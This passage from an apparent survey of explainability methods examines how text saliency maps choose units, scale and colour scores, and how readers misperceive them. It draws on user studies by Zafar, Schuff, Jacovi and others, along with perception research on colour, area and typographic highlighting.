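Readers did better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words on both tasks, but on the film reviews they did best with no highlighting. The difference in accuracy between sentences and words was not statistically significant on either task, although Zafar and colleagues describe sentences as significantly more effective. The p-values were 0.03 for the reviews and 0.10 for the articles, both above the threshold of 0.017 set after correction for multiple comparisons.

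The evidence is weaker still because the tests treat every answer as independent. The 2,150 answers for the reviews and 1,950 for the articles come from only 43 and 39 completed surveys of 50 texts each. The slow times for word highlights on the Wikipedia task come from twelve surveys, which varied widely. Participants also had to find the correct label rather than predict the model's output, so the study shows whether highlights help people classify texts, not whether they help them understand the model.

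### Choosing the unit in Sequence Salience

Sequence Salience, a tool by Tenney and colleagues at Google, lets users divide text into tokens, words, lines, sentences, paragraphs or units they define with a search pattern. The same division applies to the output, so users can select a whole sentence of the model's answer with one click. The tool sums the scores within each unit and rescales the colours to fit the totals. Users can strengthen or weaken the colours, or edit the prompt and run everything again.

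The main example is a prompt for recommending restaurant dishes, with three worked examples that each give a diner's likes and dislikes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation. A new diner likes cheese but can't eat eggs, and the dish is quiche lorraine. The model's output correctly states that the quiche contains eggs, but then recommends it as "worth trying".

The developer selects this recommendation and colours the prompt by sentence. One dark line is the analysis in the second worked example. It says the onion soup contains onions, "which you don't like", but the next line tells the diner "You have to try it", probably because someone copied that line from another example and forgot to change it. The developer corrects the line and runs the test again.

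The dark sentence led the developer to the right example, but the mistake was in another sentence, which the developer found by reading on. Colouring whole sentences makes this easier than colouring scattered words, because a sentence makes sense by itself. Colouring whole paragraphs might have included the faulty sentence in the dark area, but it would also have left more text to check.

This example is an illustration by the tool's own developers. Nobody measured whether people find such mistakes faster with the map than by rereading three short examples, and Tenney and colleagues do not report what the model recommended after the correction.

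In another of their cases, a model set up an arithmetic problem correctly but got the calculation wrong, and the colour was spread evenly over all the earlier answers. After the developer removed some calculation notes from the prompt, the colour concentrated on the right numbers, but the model still got the answer wrong.

Tenney and colleagues concede that long segments will look more important than their scores imply, and that summing over many tokens may have the same effect. They consider this minor because short segments such as punctuation did not score highly and important segments were still easy to spot. The low scores for short segments offer little reassurance, since a bias towards length would produce them too.

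### Sentences in long answers

Scoring whole sentences also makes it practical to explain models that reason in several steps. The earlier example, with a 400-token prompt and a 100-token answer, had 44,950 scores between tokens. If the prompt has 20 sentences and the answer has five, there are only 110 scores between sentences.

Walker and Ewetz, who pass influence along a graph of earlier and later text, use sentences in their experiments for this reason. They assign every token to its sentence and average the block of the token table that links two sentences:

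$$S_{IJ} = \frac{1}{|I|\,|J|} \sum_{i \in I} \sum_{j \in J} T_{ij}$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the influence of token $j$ on generated token $i$, $J$ is the earlier sentence and $I$ is the later one. They then rescale the scores so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1, which cancels the length of $I$. The length of $J$ still matters, and here averaging and summing can give opposite rankings. In this invented example all scores are positive:

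| Earlier sentence | Token scores | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, all relevant | 0.10 each | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 40 tokens, one of them decisive | 0.60 once, otherwise 0 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| 40 tokens of background | 0.02 each | 0.80 | 0.020 |

Summing the word scores in each sentence ranks the background first only because it is long. Averaging corrects this, but it ranks the sentence with the decisive word, which is also long, last, below the background. Neither rule ranks both sentences well, but if the word scores add up to the model's output, only summing preserves that total.

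Walker and Ewetz avoid choosing a rule for combining word scores when they use methods that alter the input, because they replace a whole sentence at once and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. Their experiments don't show which rule is better, because both the graph and the usual procedure it is compared with use sentence scores. In their arithmetic test, they also inserted irrelevant sentences, each reading only "Unrelated sentence.", to see whether the methods would ignore them. Summing would have ranked these sentences lower because they are short.

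### What a larger unit hides

A sentence with one colour is easier to read than a sentence with twenty, but it no longer shows which word mattered. Zafar and colleagues measured this loss of precision by deleting parts of a text in order of importance until the model changed its prediction. For BERT on film reviews, ranked by SHAP, this took 15 per cent of the text when they deleted tokens and 61 per cent when they deleted sentences. On Wikipedia articles it took 38 and 57 per cent. They suggest that the important words are spread over the whole document, so nearly every sentence must be deleted.

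Positive and negative scores can also cancel within a unit. The invented review scores −0.20 as a single sentence, a third of the magnitude of "overlong" alone, and a reader could not tell from its colour that it contains praise.

The loss of detail matters most when the question is about a particular word. In a request for legal advice, a person's name and the alleged crime may well appear in the same sentence. If that whole sentence is dark, an auditor can't tell whether the model responded to the crime, as it should, or to the name. In Sequence Salience the auditor could switch to a map of individual words, but a printed map can't be changed.

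## Colour, scaling and drawn area: the visual choices

A saliency map shows each unit's score as a patch of colour, whether the unit is a subword or a paragraph, and the reader has to estimate the score from that colour. Researchers who study graphs have long compared how well people estimate quantities from different kinds of mark.

### Colour as a carrier of quantity

In *Graphical Perception* (1984), Cleveland and McGill identified the elementary judgements people make when they read a quantity off a graph, and ranked them by accuracy. The University of Washington lecture *CSE512 Perception* gives the ranking, from most to least accurate, as position on a common scale, position on separate scales, length, slope, angle, area, volume and, last, colour (hue, saturation or density).

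That last place was more a prediction than a measurement, because colour was not among the six judgements that *An experiment in graphical perception* tested. The paper found position the most accurate, then length, then angle and slope, and finally area. Heer and Bostock later repeated the classic study with online workers. The passage of their paper that Koop (2026) quotes in a visualization course lists position, length and angle, and adds rectangular areas. They also tested transparency, but in the grid lines of charts rather than in shades that represent numbers.

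Felix, Franconeri and Bertini (2017), in *Taking Word Clouds Apart*, did test colour on words. They showed 60 people sets of 24 keywords, each with a value, and marked two of the words with small triangles. Participants picked the word with the smaller value and estimated the proportion between the two. The value appeared as the colour intensity of the letters, as font size, as a bar under the word or as a circle beside it. The measure of error was

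$$\log_2\!\left(|p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{guess}}| + \tfrac{1}{8}\right)$$

where both proportions are percentages, so one extra unit means roughly twice the error. In the invented review "Not bad, but overlong.", the score of "Not" is 83 per cent of the size of that of "overlong", and a reader who guessed 60 per cent would be off by 23 points.

Bars and circles led to smaller errors than colour intensity and font size. The uncertainty ranges for individual encodings partly overlapped, but the difference was clear when Felix and colleagues pooled the encodings of each kind. Their ranking also agrees with the older studies. Bars and circles should also lead to smaller errors in saliency maps, but the difference will probably not be the same size, because the experiment coloured letters instead of backgrounds, had no negative values and used separate keywords instead of sentences.

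For other tasks, the weakness of colour mattered less. Participants found a given word faster when font size or colour showed the values, but only when the word had a high value. In another test, 150 people looked at keywords from hospital reviews for 30 seconds and then named the patients' complaints. They did about as well with plain words as with words styled to show their values. Felix and colleagues say colour intensity was the only encoding clearly worse than plain words, but they also report that all the ranges overlapped considerably.

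A developer looking for one suspicious word in a prompt loses little by using colour, but someone who wants to know whether one word counted twice as much as another needs the numerical scores. The scores are especially useful when the words are far apart, because the distance between compared objects affected accuracy in *An experiment in graphical perception*.

### Normalization

Before the program can colour the words, it needs a rule for which score gets the strongest colour. The table compares three rules on the invented review, first with its original scores and then with scores ten times smaller. The smaller scores come from a model whose output is barely affected by the review. It returns −0.02, which is close to undecided.

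| Word | Score | Divided by the largest score | Fixed scale up to 1 | Fixed scale up to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overlong | −0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Not | +0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| bad | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| overlong | −0.06 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Not | +0.05 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| bad | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Dividing by the largest score gives both reviews the same colours. Every map will have a word at full intensity, even when no word had much effect. The rule also makes a word's colour depend on the rest of the text. If "and dreadful" were added to the review and "dreadful" scored −2.40, the intensity of "overlong" would fall from 1.00 to 0.25 and that of "Not" from 0.83 to 0.21, although their scores had not changed.

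Dividing each score by the sum of all magnitudes, here 1.20, gives "overlong" 0.50 and "Not" 0.42. With this scaling, the colours also depend on the length of the text. The average share in a 400-word prompt is 1/400, so a program that reserves full colour for a share of 1 will draw an almost white page.

On a fixed scale, the same score always has the same colour, so readers can compare maps of different texts. However, small scores produce pale maps. With a limit of 1, the second review in the table is practically blank. This accurately reflects the model's nearly neutral prediction, but readers can't see which word decided it.

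A lower limit makes the colours stronger but clips the scores beyond it. With a limit of 0.40, "overlong" and "Not" become equally dark, and a word that scored −5 would look the same. A reasonable compromise is to set the limit from a whole collection of texts, for instance so that only one score in a hundred exceeds it, and to print that limit in the legend.

A curve can also lift weak scores without clipping strong ones. Taking the square root of the intensities in the third column raises "bad" from 0.17 to 0.41 and "Not" from 0.83 to 0.91. This makes "bad" easy to see, but readers who assume that twice the colour intensity means twice the score will misjudge the ratios.

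Maps that readers will compare across texts, models or training runs need a common fixed scale. For a single text, dividing every score by the largest uses the whole range of colours. This removes the scores' absolute size, which a caption such as "full colour = 0.60" restores.

DIANNA, an open-source library of explanation methods, uses a fixed scale from −1 to 1 by default and draws a colour bar under the text. These limits suit scores that are changes in a probability, which can't exceed 1 in size. Scores in a model's raw output units have no such bound, so the default could clip the scores of half the words, and users would have to set the range themselves.

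### Drawn area

A coloured background is as wide as its word. If a reader judges a word by its total colour, roughly intensity multiplied by number of letters, then "Overlong" (1.00 × 8 = 8) seems 3.2 times as important as "Not" (0.83 × 3 = 2.5), although its score is only 1.2 times as high.

Readers may not add up colour in this way, but there is evidence that area interferes with related judgements. *Quantity estimation in visualizations of tagged text* (Correll, Alexander and Gleicher, 2013) examined how well people estimate the number of words with a given background colour. *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding* (Alexander, Chang and colleagues) reports that accuracy in that study dropped dramatically when more words took up less coloured area. Adjusting the area of the backgrounds counteracted the bias.

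Alexander and colleagues studied font size by highlighting two words in a word cloud and asking participants which had the larger font. When both fonts were the same size, 31 participants chose an eight-letter word over a five-letter word 59 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no bias. In a further experiment, all the words had eight letters but some were wider, and the bias remained when the font sizes were close. It disappeared when words differed by three letters but had the same width, which suggests that the bias depends on a word's width rather than its number of letters.

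But the bias was modest. Average accuracy in the experiments on word length stayed near or above 90 per cent, even though the fonts differed by only a few pixels. Colour intensity may be more vulnerable to bias than font size, since people read it less exactly than bars or circles, but these experiments didn't test colour.

To correct this, they put every word in a padded box, with equal widths for words in the same font size. This improved accuracy even in the worst cases. If every box were eight letters wide, "overlong" in the review would have 8 units of colour and "Not" 6.7, which restores the ratio of 1.2. But the four words would take up the width of 32 letters instead of 17. Gaps of that size do little harm in a word cloud but make a paragraph tiresome to read.

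One could also divide each score by the number of letters in the word. "Not" then has 0.50/3 = 0.167 per letter and "overlong" 0.60/8 = 0.075, so after division by the largest value their intensities are 1.00 and 0.45. The total amounts of colour, 3.0 and 3.6, are in the same ratio as the scores, but a reader who compares shades will think "Not" is more than twice as important. As long as words differ in width, no intensity rule can suit both readers who compare shades and readers who compare total colour.

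The problem is worse for larger units, such as sentences. If every word in two sentences of 10 and 40 words scores 0.02, the summed scores are 0.20 and 0.80. Colouring by the sum gives the longer sentence four times the intensity over four times the area, or 16 times as much colour. Colouring by the mean would give both sentences the same shade, so the longer one would have four times as much colour, which matches the ratio of the sums. This is an argument for colouring by the mean, even where the sum is the right score to report.

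Boxes around single tokens also show where each unit ends. If the colour continues through the spaces between words, two neighbouring words of similar shade merge into one band that looks like a phrase with one score. White gaps prevent this, but they also separate subwords that belong to the same word. DIANNA's drawing function adds a space after every token it receives, so if "overlong" were split into "over" and "long", it would appear as two words, and the reader might not realize that the model's text had no space there.

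### Sequential and diverging scales

A sequential colour scale runs from white to one dark colour and suits scores that can't be negative, such as gradient norms. A diverging scale has a neutral middle and a different colour at each end, and suits signed scores. A sequential scale misrepresents signed scores. If the program colours words by magnitude, "Not" and "overlong" seem to push the prediction in the same direction, although their scores have opposite signs. If the scale runs from the lowest score to the highest, "overlong", at −0.60, becomes the whitest word in the review although it has the largest effect.

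A diverging scale misleads in a less obvious way when its middle isn't at zero. Some programs assign the two ends of the scale to the lowest and highest scores. In the review, these are −0.60 and +0.50, so the middle falls at −0.05. "But", which scores 0, gets a faint blue tint, and "bad", which scores −0.10, gets an equally faint red one. An irrelevant word therefore appears to have a small favourable effect. Setting both ends at the same distance from zero, as DIANNA does by default, avoids this.

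Even when zero is in the right place on the colour scale, scores of equal size may not look equally strong. DIANNA's default scale runs from blue for −1 through white to red for +1, behind black text. The table gives the lightness of its colours on a standard scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), on which equal steps should look about equal. The last column gives their contrast with black text, calculated with the formula from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which set a minimum of 4.5 for text of ordinary size.

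| Score | Colour | Lightness | Contrast with black letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | full blue | 32 | 2.4 |
| −0.5 | half blue | 59 | 6.4 |
| 0 | white | 100 | 21 |
| +0.5 | half red | 68 | 8.6 |
| +1.0 | full red | 53 | 5.3 |

Lightness drops by 32 points from 0 to +0.5 but by only 15 from +0.5 to +1.0, so differences between strong scores are harder to see than differences between weak ones. The blue side also gets darker than the red side. On a black-and-white printout, the sign disappears and a score of −0.5 looks nearly as dark as one of +1.0. Lightness is only part of what people perceive, since colours also become more vivid towards the ends, but a designer can choose a scale whose lightness falls evenly and equally on both sides.

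### Legibility, colour blindness and the meaning of red

The table also shows that black letters on full blue fall well short of the accessibility standard, so the word with the strongest negative score is the hardest to read. The Center for Civic Design's *Attention-grabbing style* warns that colours without enough contrast can make any font illegible.

White letters would solve the problem on full blue, where their contrast is 8.6, but on full red it is only 4.0. A program could switch between black and white letters, but this would add a sudden jump in the middle of a gradual scale. Ending the scale at half strength keeps black letters readable everywhere, with a contrast of at least 6.4, but leaves fewer distinguishable shades.

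Red and green are the worst of the common colour pairs because about one man in twelve of European descent, and far fewer women, have trouble telling them apart. If the two colours are also equally light, these readers can see that "Not" and "overlong" both mattered but can't tell which counted in the film's favour. Blue and red, or blue and orange, avoid most of this problem. A plus or minus sign in front of the strongest words would work for everyone, including people who print the map in grey.

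In Europe and North America, green also usually suggests approval or gain and red suggests danger or loss, while Chinese stock tables show gains in red and losses in green. The sign of an attribution score shows only whether a word pushed the model towards or away from the class being explained. In a hate speech classifier, a positive score means that a word pushed the text towards the label "hateful", and colouring that word green can suggest the opposite. If the explained class changes from "favourable" to "unfavourable", "overlong" turns from red to green, although the review and the model are the same. Colours without an obvious moral meaning, such as blue and orange, lower the risk of misreading.

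Some distortions come from details that no caption mentions. DIANNA's function can draw the full text and colour only the tokens that have scores. It leaves tokens without a score unpainted and paints those that score 0 white, so the two look the same on a white page. In this mode it also looks up each score by the token's spelling and takes the first match. If "not" occurs first before "bad" and later before "funny", both occurrences get the first one's colour. If a user makes the colours more transparent, the words fade but the colour bar does not, which a comment in the code marks as still to be fixed.

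These are the defaults of one library, and other programs have their own.

### Bold, font size and other highlighting

Colour is an alternative to older typesetting devices for highlighting text. Strobelt, Oelke and colleagues (2016) compared nine highlighting techniques in three online experiments in *Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques*. Johnson describes the designs in a class presentation with the same title.

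In the first experiment, 45 people saw a text of 673 words with 20 words highlighted at random, and had to find as many as they could within a time limit. A larger font worked best. Borders and colour also did well, and coloured backgrounds may work better than coloured letters because they cover a larger area. Italics and wider letter spacing did poorly, perhaps because ordinary text already contains slanted strokes and uneven gaps.

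In the second experiment, 30 people searched for words highlighted in one way among words highlighted in a second way or in both. Some pairs of techniques interfered significantly with each other. In the third, 24 people searched only for words highlighted in both ways. Only one combination made words easier to find than either of its techniques alone: underlining with wider spacing, which are both fairly weak. To make two features stand out in the same text, the guidelines suggest pairs such as bold with a yellow background, or a border with red letters.

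These experiments tested only yes-or-no highlighting. Font size can do well in them and poorly in the tests by Felix and colleagues, because finding a large word is a different task from estimating how much larger it is. The 20 target words also made up only 3 per cent of the text, whereas a saliency map may tint nearly every word, so strongly tinted words have less chance to stand out.

*How Effective are Uni- and Multivariate Typographic Encodings?*, a Eurographics study by Bäuerle, Brath and El-Assady (2022), examines how many grades a typographic device can convey. In sessions of three and a half hours, 16 participants sorted short texts into boxes by their boldness, slant or letter spacing. Bäuerle and colleagues varied the difference between neighbouring grades and the font size (12, 20 and 28 pixels) and counted the texts placed in the wrong box.

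| Device | Grades that readers can tell apart | Effect of larger type |
|---|---|---|
| Boldness | 4 below 20 pixels, up to 10 from 20 pixels | fewer errors |
| Slant | up to 7 | fewer errors up to a point, then no gain or more errors |
| Letter spacing | up to 11 | more errors |

The figures for slant and spacing assume slopes of up to 45 degrees in either direction and gaps of up to 10 millimetres between letters, which are too extreme for running text. Boldness is the realistic option, but text on a screen is often about 12 pixels high, which leaves only four grades of boldness. If each grade covers a quarter of the range from 0 to 1, "overlong" (1.00) and "Not" (0.83) are equally bold, and so are "bad" (0.17) and "but" (0).

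The study also tested texts in which two devices varied independently. Errors in judging boldness did not increase when slant or spacing varied too. Errors in judging slant rose by 3,580 per cent when spacing varied, though the rise is probably so large because there were few errors with slant alone. Boldness thus combines well with other devices, so it could show the size of a score while a pale background colour shows the sign. The letters would stay legible, and a grey printout would still show the sizes. But neither study tested that combination on attribution scores, and Bäuerle and colleagues' 16 participants were all in their twenties.

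Leung and Cockburn (2021), in *Design Framework for Interactive Highlighting Techniques*, observe that studies of highlighting use such different methods and units that their results are hard to apply to a new case, and that practitioners rely on rules of thumb instead.

### Shades or a cut-off

O'Reilly's handbook entry *069 Highlighting* recommends highlighting at most 10 per cent of what is visible, because "when everything is highlighted, nothing is highlighted". That would allow two words in a 20-word sentence and 40 in a 400-word prompt. A saliency map can follow this rule by dropping the shades and marking only the words with the highest scores.

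The result is easier to see and to describe. Every marked word can have the same light background, so contrast is no problem, and readers don't have to compare shades, which they do badly. Instead, they look for a few marked words among many plain ones, the task that Strobelt and colleagues tested.

Marking only the highest-scoring words can exaggerate small differences in score and hide large ones. If four words score 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, marking the top two leaves the third unmarked, although it scores only 0.01 less than the second. If they score 0.90, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the same rule makes the first two look equally important. A cut-off also makes it easier to mistake the marked words for a full account of what informed the decision.

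How much the map leaves out depends on the cut-off rule. Marking a fixed number of words has the same fault as dividing by the largest score: it highlights words even when none had much effect. Marking only words above a fixed minimum score avoids this. It may leave a text unmarked, which is informative if the caption gives the minimum. A third rule marks the fewest words whose magnitudes add up to a set share of the total, such as 80 per cent. In the review, "overlong" and "Not" account for 1.10 of 1.20, or 92 per cent, so two words suffice. In a text of 20 words with equal scores, the rule would mark 16, and the reader would see that the effect was spread out.

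Three or four distinct shades are a compromise between a cut-off and a continuous scale. Readers can match each shade to a legend, and the map still separates strong words from weak ones. Scores just above and below a boundary still look more different than they are, so the legend should give the boundaries as numbers.

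## Experiments on how people read the colours

Most of the evidence on colour and area comes from word clouds, charts and highlighted search terms. Schuff and colleagues tested saliency maps directly, in three experiments with a total of 135 people. Participants saw one sentence at a time, with its words on red backgrounds of different strengths. They rated how important one particular word had been to the model, from 1 ("not important at all") to 7 ("very important").

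No shade has a correct rating, so the experiments looked for anything other than colour that shifts the ratings. If readers consistently rate long words higher than short words of the same shade, the display distorts the scores.

### A study without a model

In the first study, 50 workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk each rated one word in each of 150 short English sentences from online reviews, giving 7,500 ratings. The instructions presented the colours as the explanation of a sentiment model that did not exist. Each word's colour showed a random score between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each participant.

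Schuff and colleagues used random scores, which cover all shades evenly. Random scores also produce maps that make no sense, which the researchers wanted because a real model's reasoning may make no sense either. They also separate a word's colour from its meaning. A real sentiment model would give "terrible" a dark background nearly every time, so nobody could tell whether readers rated it 7 for its colour or its meaning. With random scores, "terrible" and the full stop are each pale as often as they are dark.

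Readers who find a map absurd may rely on their own judgement more than they would with a plausible one, so the study could overstate how much readers' own opinions influence their ratings.

A monospaced font kept the coloured area exactly proportional to the number of letters. Participants rated only one word per sentence, so that their answer for one word would not influence the next. They had no practice round, because the researchers wanted to see whether ratings change with experience. The researchers included three trap sentences to detect inattentive participants, and replaced one worker who failed all three.

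### What the statistical model separates

Each rating reflects several influences at once, such as the word's colour, its length, and the participant's habit of giving high or low numbers. Schuff and colleagues separated them with an ordinal generalized additive mixed model. It assumes that every word has a position $\eta$ on a continuous scale of perceived importance, which is a sum of separate contributions:

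$$\eta = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + r_{\text{reader}} + r_{\text{sentence}}$$

"Additive" refers to this sum. Each $f$ is a curve fitted to the data, so its contribution can rise and then fall. "Mixed" refers to the last two terms, which account for differences between individual readers and sentences. The full model also allows readers to differ in how strongly they respond to colour and includes joint effects of pairs of factors.

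An ordinal model treats the ratings as ordered but does not assume they are equally spaced. It estimates the boundaries between them. In the English study the six boundaries were at −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.10 and 9.22, so a word at 3.0 falls in the range for a rating of 3 and a word at 3.5 in the range for a 4.

Suppose five extra letters add 0.5 to a word's position (an invented figure). A word at 3.0 would then move from a rating of 3 to a 4, while one at 2.0 would stay at 3. Since the boundaries between ratings are about 2 apart, an effect of 0.5 raises the rating by roughly a quarter of a point on average.

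With thousands of ratings, even a small effect can have a tiny p-value, which shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is visible in how far each curve moves up and down the scale.

### What shifted the ratings in English

Colour had by far the greatest influence on the ratings. Ratings rose with the strength of the red, except close to full strength, where they no longer rose consistently. So readers broadly interpret the map as intended.

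Five other factors also had significant effects, of which word length is the most relevant to the design of the display. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and fell again for longer words. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured area. The fall suggests that readers don't simply add up all the colour on a word, since total colour keeps growing after the eighth letter. The earlier calculation that "overlong" carries 3.2 times as much colour as "Not" therefore probably exaggerates the difference readers perceive.

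Readers rated words lower in longer sentences. The researchers suggest that a long sentence shows more shades, so a given red is less likely to look like the maximum. Similarly, readers tend to rate a word of the same shade lower when it is the fourth darkest in its sentence than when it is the darkest.

Participants' comments support this explanation. One rated "Best" 2 because other words in the sentence were a deeper red. Another counted four levels of highlighting and rated the third darkest 3. Readers who judge colours relative to one another lose part of the benefit of a fixed colour scale.

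Ratings also increased over the course of the experiment and were still rising at the 150th sentence. The researchers suspect that people start cautiously, to leave room on the scale for more extreme cases. If so, people may be changing how they use the rating scale rather than how they understand the colours.

The last factor was the word's sentiment. Participants gave strongly negative or positive words higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. They apparently confused how much a word influenced the model with how much it would have influenced them. Psychologists call this attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of the one they were asked.

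One participant described discounting the colour of a full stop. The map showed it in red, but the participant gave it only a 3, unsure why a full stop would be important, although a model can rely on punctuation.

In other comments, some readers treated a very faint tint as no colour at all, and one concluded from such a tint that the model "probably didn't even notice" a surname.

Capitalization, grammatical role, position in the sentence and the word's frequency in the language had no significant effect.

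### German sentences and real scores

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings. The scores were again random, but the imaginary model now checked facts, and the sentences were longer. Word length, sentence length and order of display again had significant effects, but rank within the sentence no longer did. The effect of word length now levelled off at about 15 letters instead of reversing, and ratings stopped rising about halfway through the experiment.

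In German, capitalization, grammatical role and position in the sentence affected the ratings, although they had not in English. The German rating boundaries are 1.7 apart on average, so effects on the scale can be converted into rating points. A word in all capitals was 1.91 higher on the scale than a word in lower case, or about one rating point, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.96. An initial capital added 0.41, about a quarter of a point. This effect is small but applies to many words, because German capitalizes every noun.

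Among grammatical roles, expressions of time such as "today" had the highest estimate, 1.70 above punctuation marks, followed by numbers at 1.39. Each difference amounts to almost a full rating point. Both are probably too high, because they are the largest of more than thirty uncertain estimates. Still, they make sense as attribute substitution, since dates and numbers matter to a person checking a fact, whatever their colour.

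In the last experiment, 60 new participants rated words in another 150 English review sentences. This time the colours showed integrated gradients computed for a real sentiment model. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars, which gave 9,000 ratings.

With ordinary colours, word length and rank again had significant effects, and word frequency did for the first time. Sentence length, order and sentiment had no significant effect. This is weak evidence that they don't matter, because only 3,000 ratings were for ordinary colours, compared with 7,500 in the first study. Sentiment came close to significance, with a p-value of 0.06. Its effect is also harder to detect with real scores, because emotional words are presumably dark more often, which makes the effects of sentiment and colour harder to separate.

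### Bars and corrected colours

The experiment with real scores also tested two remedies. One replaced the colours with a bar for each word. Each bar has a visible top and bottom, which stand for 1 and 0, and takes up the same space whether the word is long or short.

The other kept the colours but adjusted them in advance. Schuff and colleagues used their statistical model of the English readers to predict how important each word would seem, and compared this with how important a word with the same score would seem in a neutral setting:

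$$b = u(s', x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $s$ is the original score and $s'$ is the corrected one, which starts equal to $s$. $x$ contains the word's length, sentence and other properties, $x_{\text{ref}}$ contains those of the reference word, and $u$ is the predicted perceived importance. If $b$ is positive, readers will probably overrate the word, so the program makes it slightly paler, and if $b$ is negative, the program makes it slightly darker. The program repeats this across the sentence many times, in ever smaller steps, because changing one word's colour can change the ranks of all the others.

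In "many thanks 2scompany ...", the correction made "thanks" paler and the other parts, including the dots, darker. According to the researchers' calculations, it removed all the bias in "Horrible service." and 76 per cent of it in the one-word review "Rubbish". But these figures come from the same statistical model that produced the correction, so testing whether it works would require new readers.

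The choice of reference word is also odd. To find a neutral one, the researchers drew 10,001 random combinations of properties and took the one with the median predicted importance. This was a strongly negative word of about 25 letters in a sentence of about four words. The researchers had removed all words of 20 letters or more before fitting the model, so the reference lies outside the data the model was fitted to.

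The results with new readers were mixed:

| Factor | Ordinary colours | Corrected colours | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | effect | effect, with a different curve | none |
| Order of display | none | none | effect |
| Rank in the sentence | effect | effect | effect |
| Word frequency | effect | effect | effect |
| Sentence length | none | effect | none |
| Word's own sentiment | none | effect | none |
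| Capitalization | none | effect | none |
| Position in the sentence | none | none | effect |

"None" means that the effect was not statistically significant.

Bars removed the influence of word length, and the fitted curve was practically flat. This suggests that the coloured area had caused the effect. If readers simply considered long words more important, the effect should have persisted with bars, since the words were just as long.

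Bars did not also reduce the effect of rank, although the researchers had expected them to because the top and bottom give readers a fixed standard. People apparently compare words with their neighbours even when they could read each value off its own scale.

The case for corrected colours is weaker. Schuff and colleagues report that the correction removed the effect of order, and the curve for order is flat with the corrected colours. But order had no significant effect with ordinary colours in this experiment either (p = 0.26), so the comparison is weak evidence that the correction worked. Sentence length, sentiment and capitalization had significant effects only with the corrected colours. The correction was based on how people read random maps, and it may have overcompensated when other people read maps of real scores.

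Both remedies also changed the overall level of the ratings. Corrected colours raised it by 1.11 on the model's scale, or about 0.7 of a rating point, and bars lowered it by 0.60, or about 0.4 of a point. This shift is harmless if everyone uses the same display, but it would mislead someone comparing a report that uses bars with one that uses colours.

These results favour bars for a developer who needs to compare words of different length. The correction requires a fitted model of the readers and even the number of maps each person has already seen, and it did not remove any firmly established effect.

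### Neighbouring words

A word's rank depends on the whole sentence. Jacovi and colleagues, the same five researchers, asked whether the words immediately next to it matter in particular. Their example sentence says that a company has its headquarters "in New York since its IPO". They asked whether the shade of "New" changes how important "York" seems, and whether it matters that "New York" is a phrase and "York since" is not.

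The researchers recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk and used 150 sentences from Wikipedia. The question and the seven-point scale were the same as before, and the supposed model's task was again to check facts. Sixty-four participants saw random scores, and 36 saw SHAP scores from a real language model. The statistical analysis controlled for the word's own shade, its length and the other factors from the earlier studies. The researchers also added the difference in shade between the word and each neighbour, treating neighbours inside and outside the same phrase separately.

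A neighbour can influence a rating in two directions. In assimilation, a dark neighbour makes the word seem more important, as if some of its colour had leaked across. A dark "New" would then raise the rating of "York". In contrast, a dark neighbour makes the word seem less important, so a dark "since" would lower the rating of "York". Both effects occurred, but the two experiments disagree about where:

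| Neighbour | Random scores, 64 people | SHAP scores, 36 people |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | assimilation for words of medium shade (p = 0.04) | no significant effect (p = 0.49) |
| Left, outside the phrase | contrast (p = 0.002) | no significant effect (p = 0.37) |
| Right, same phrase | no significant effect (p = 0.58) | assimilation for pale words, contrast for medium ones (p = 0.01) |
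| Right, outside the phrase | contrast (p = 0.05) | no significant effect (p = 0.06) |

Jacovi and colleagues count the difference between left and right among the results that both experiments share, and the two sides did differ in each. But in the experiment with SHAP scores, the only significant effect came from the one kind of neighbour that had none in the experiment with random scores. The smaller number of participants could explain why three effects disappeared, but not why a new one appeared on the other side.

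The researchers suspect the difference arises because SHAP scores depend on one another, whereas random scores are independent. When neighbouring words have related scores, there are fewer combinations of dark and pale, so the analysis has less data in some parts of the range.

They explain the two directions using psychology experiments by Förster and colleagues, which linked assimilation to attention to the whole and contrast to attention to details. Readers may see "New York" as one thing and let its parts blend, but compare "York" and "since" as separate items. This fits the results for random scores fairly well, but it doesn't explain why a right-hand neighbour in the same phrase should produce both effects with SHAP scores and neither with random ones.

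Some of the p-values are also close to the usual limit of 0.05. Each experiment tested four kinds of neighbour, and correcting for four tests would lower the limit to 0.0125. In the experiment with random scores, the effect of contrast from the left would clearly remain significant, but the two other effects would not. The researchers found similar patterns when they tried other definitions of a phrase and other thresholds. The results therefore don't depend on one particular definition, but all these checks used the same ratings.

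The results suggest that neighbouring words can shift a word's rating. It is still unclear which neighbour does so and in which direction, so designers can't yet use these results to adjust the colours. The results do give them one more reason to consider colouring whole phrases.

### Which effects recur

Jacovi and colleagues controlled for the earlier factors, so they could also check whether those effects appeared again. Their two experiments bring the total to five. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect with ordinary colours. A dash means the factor was not in the reported analysis.

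| Factor | Reviews, random scores | German, random scores | Reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random scores | Wikipedia, SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of display | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank in the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
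| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Capitalization | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Word's own sentiment | yes | – | no | – | – |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |
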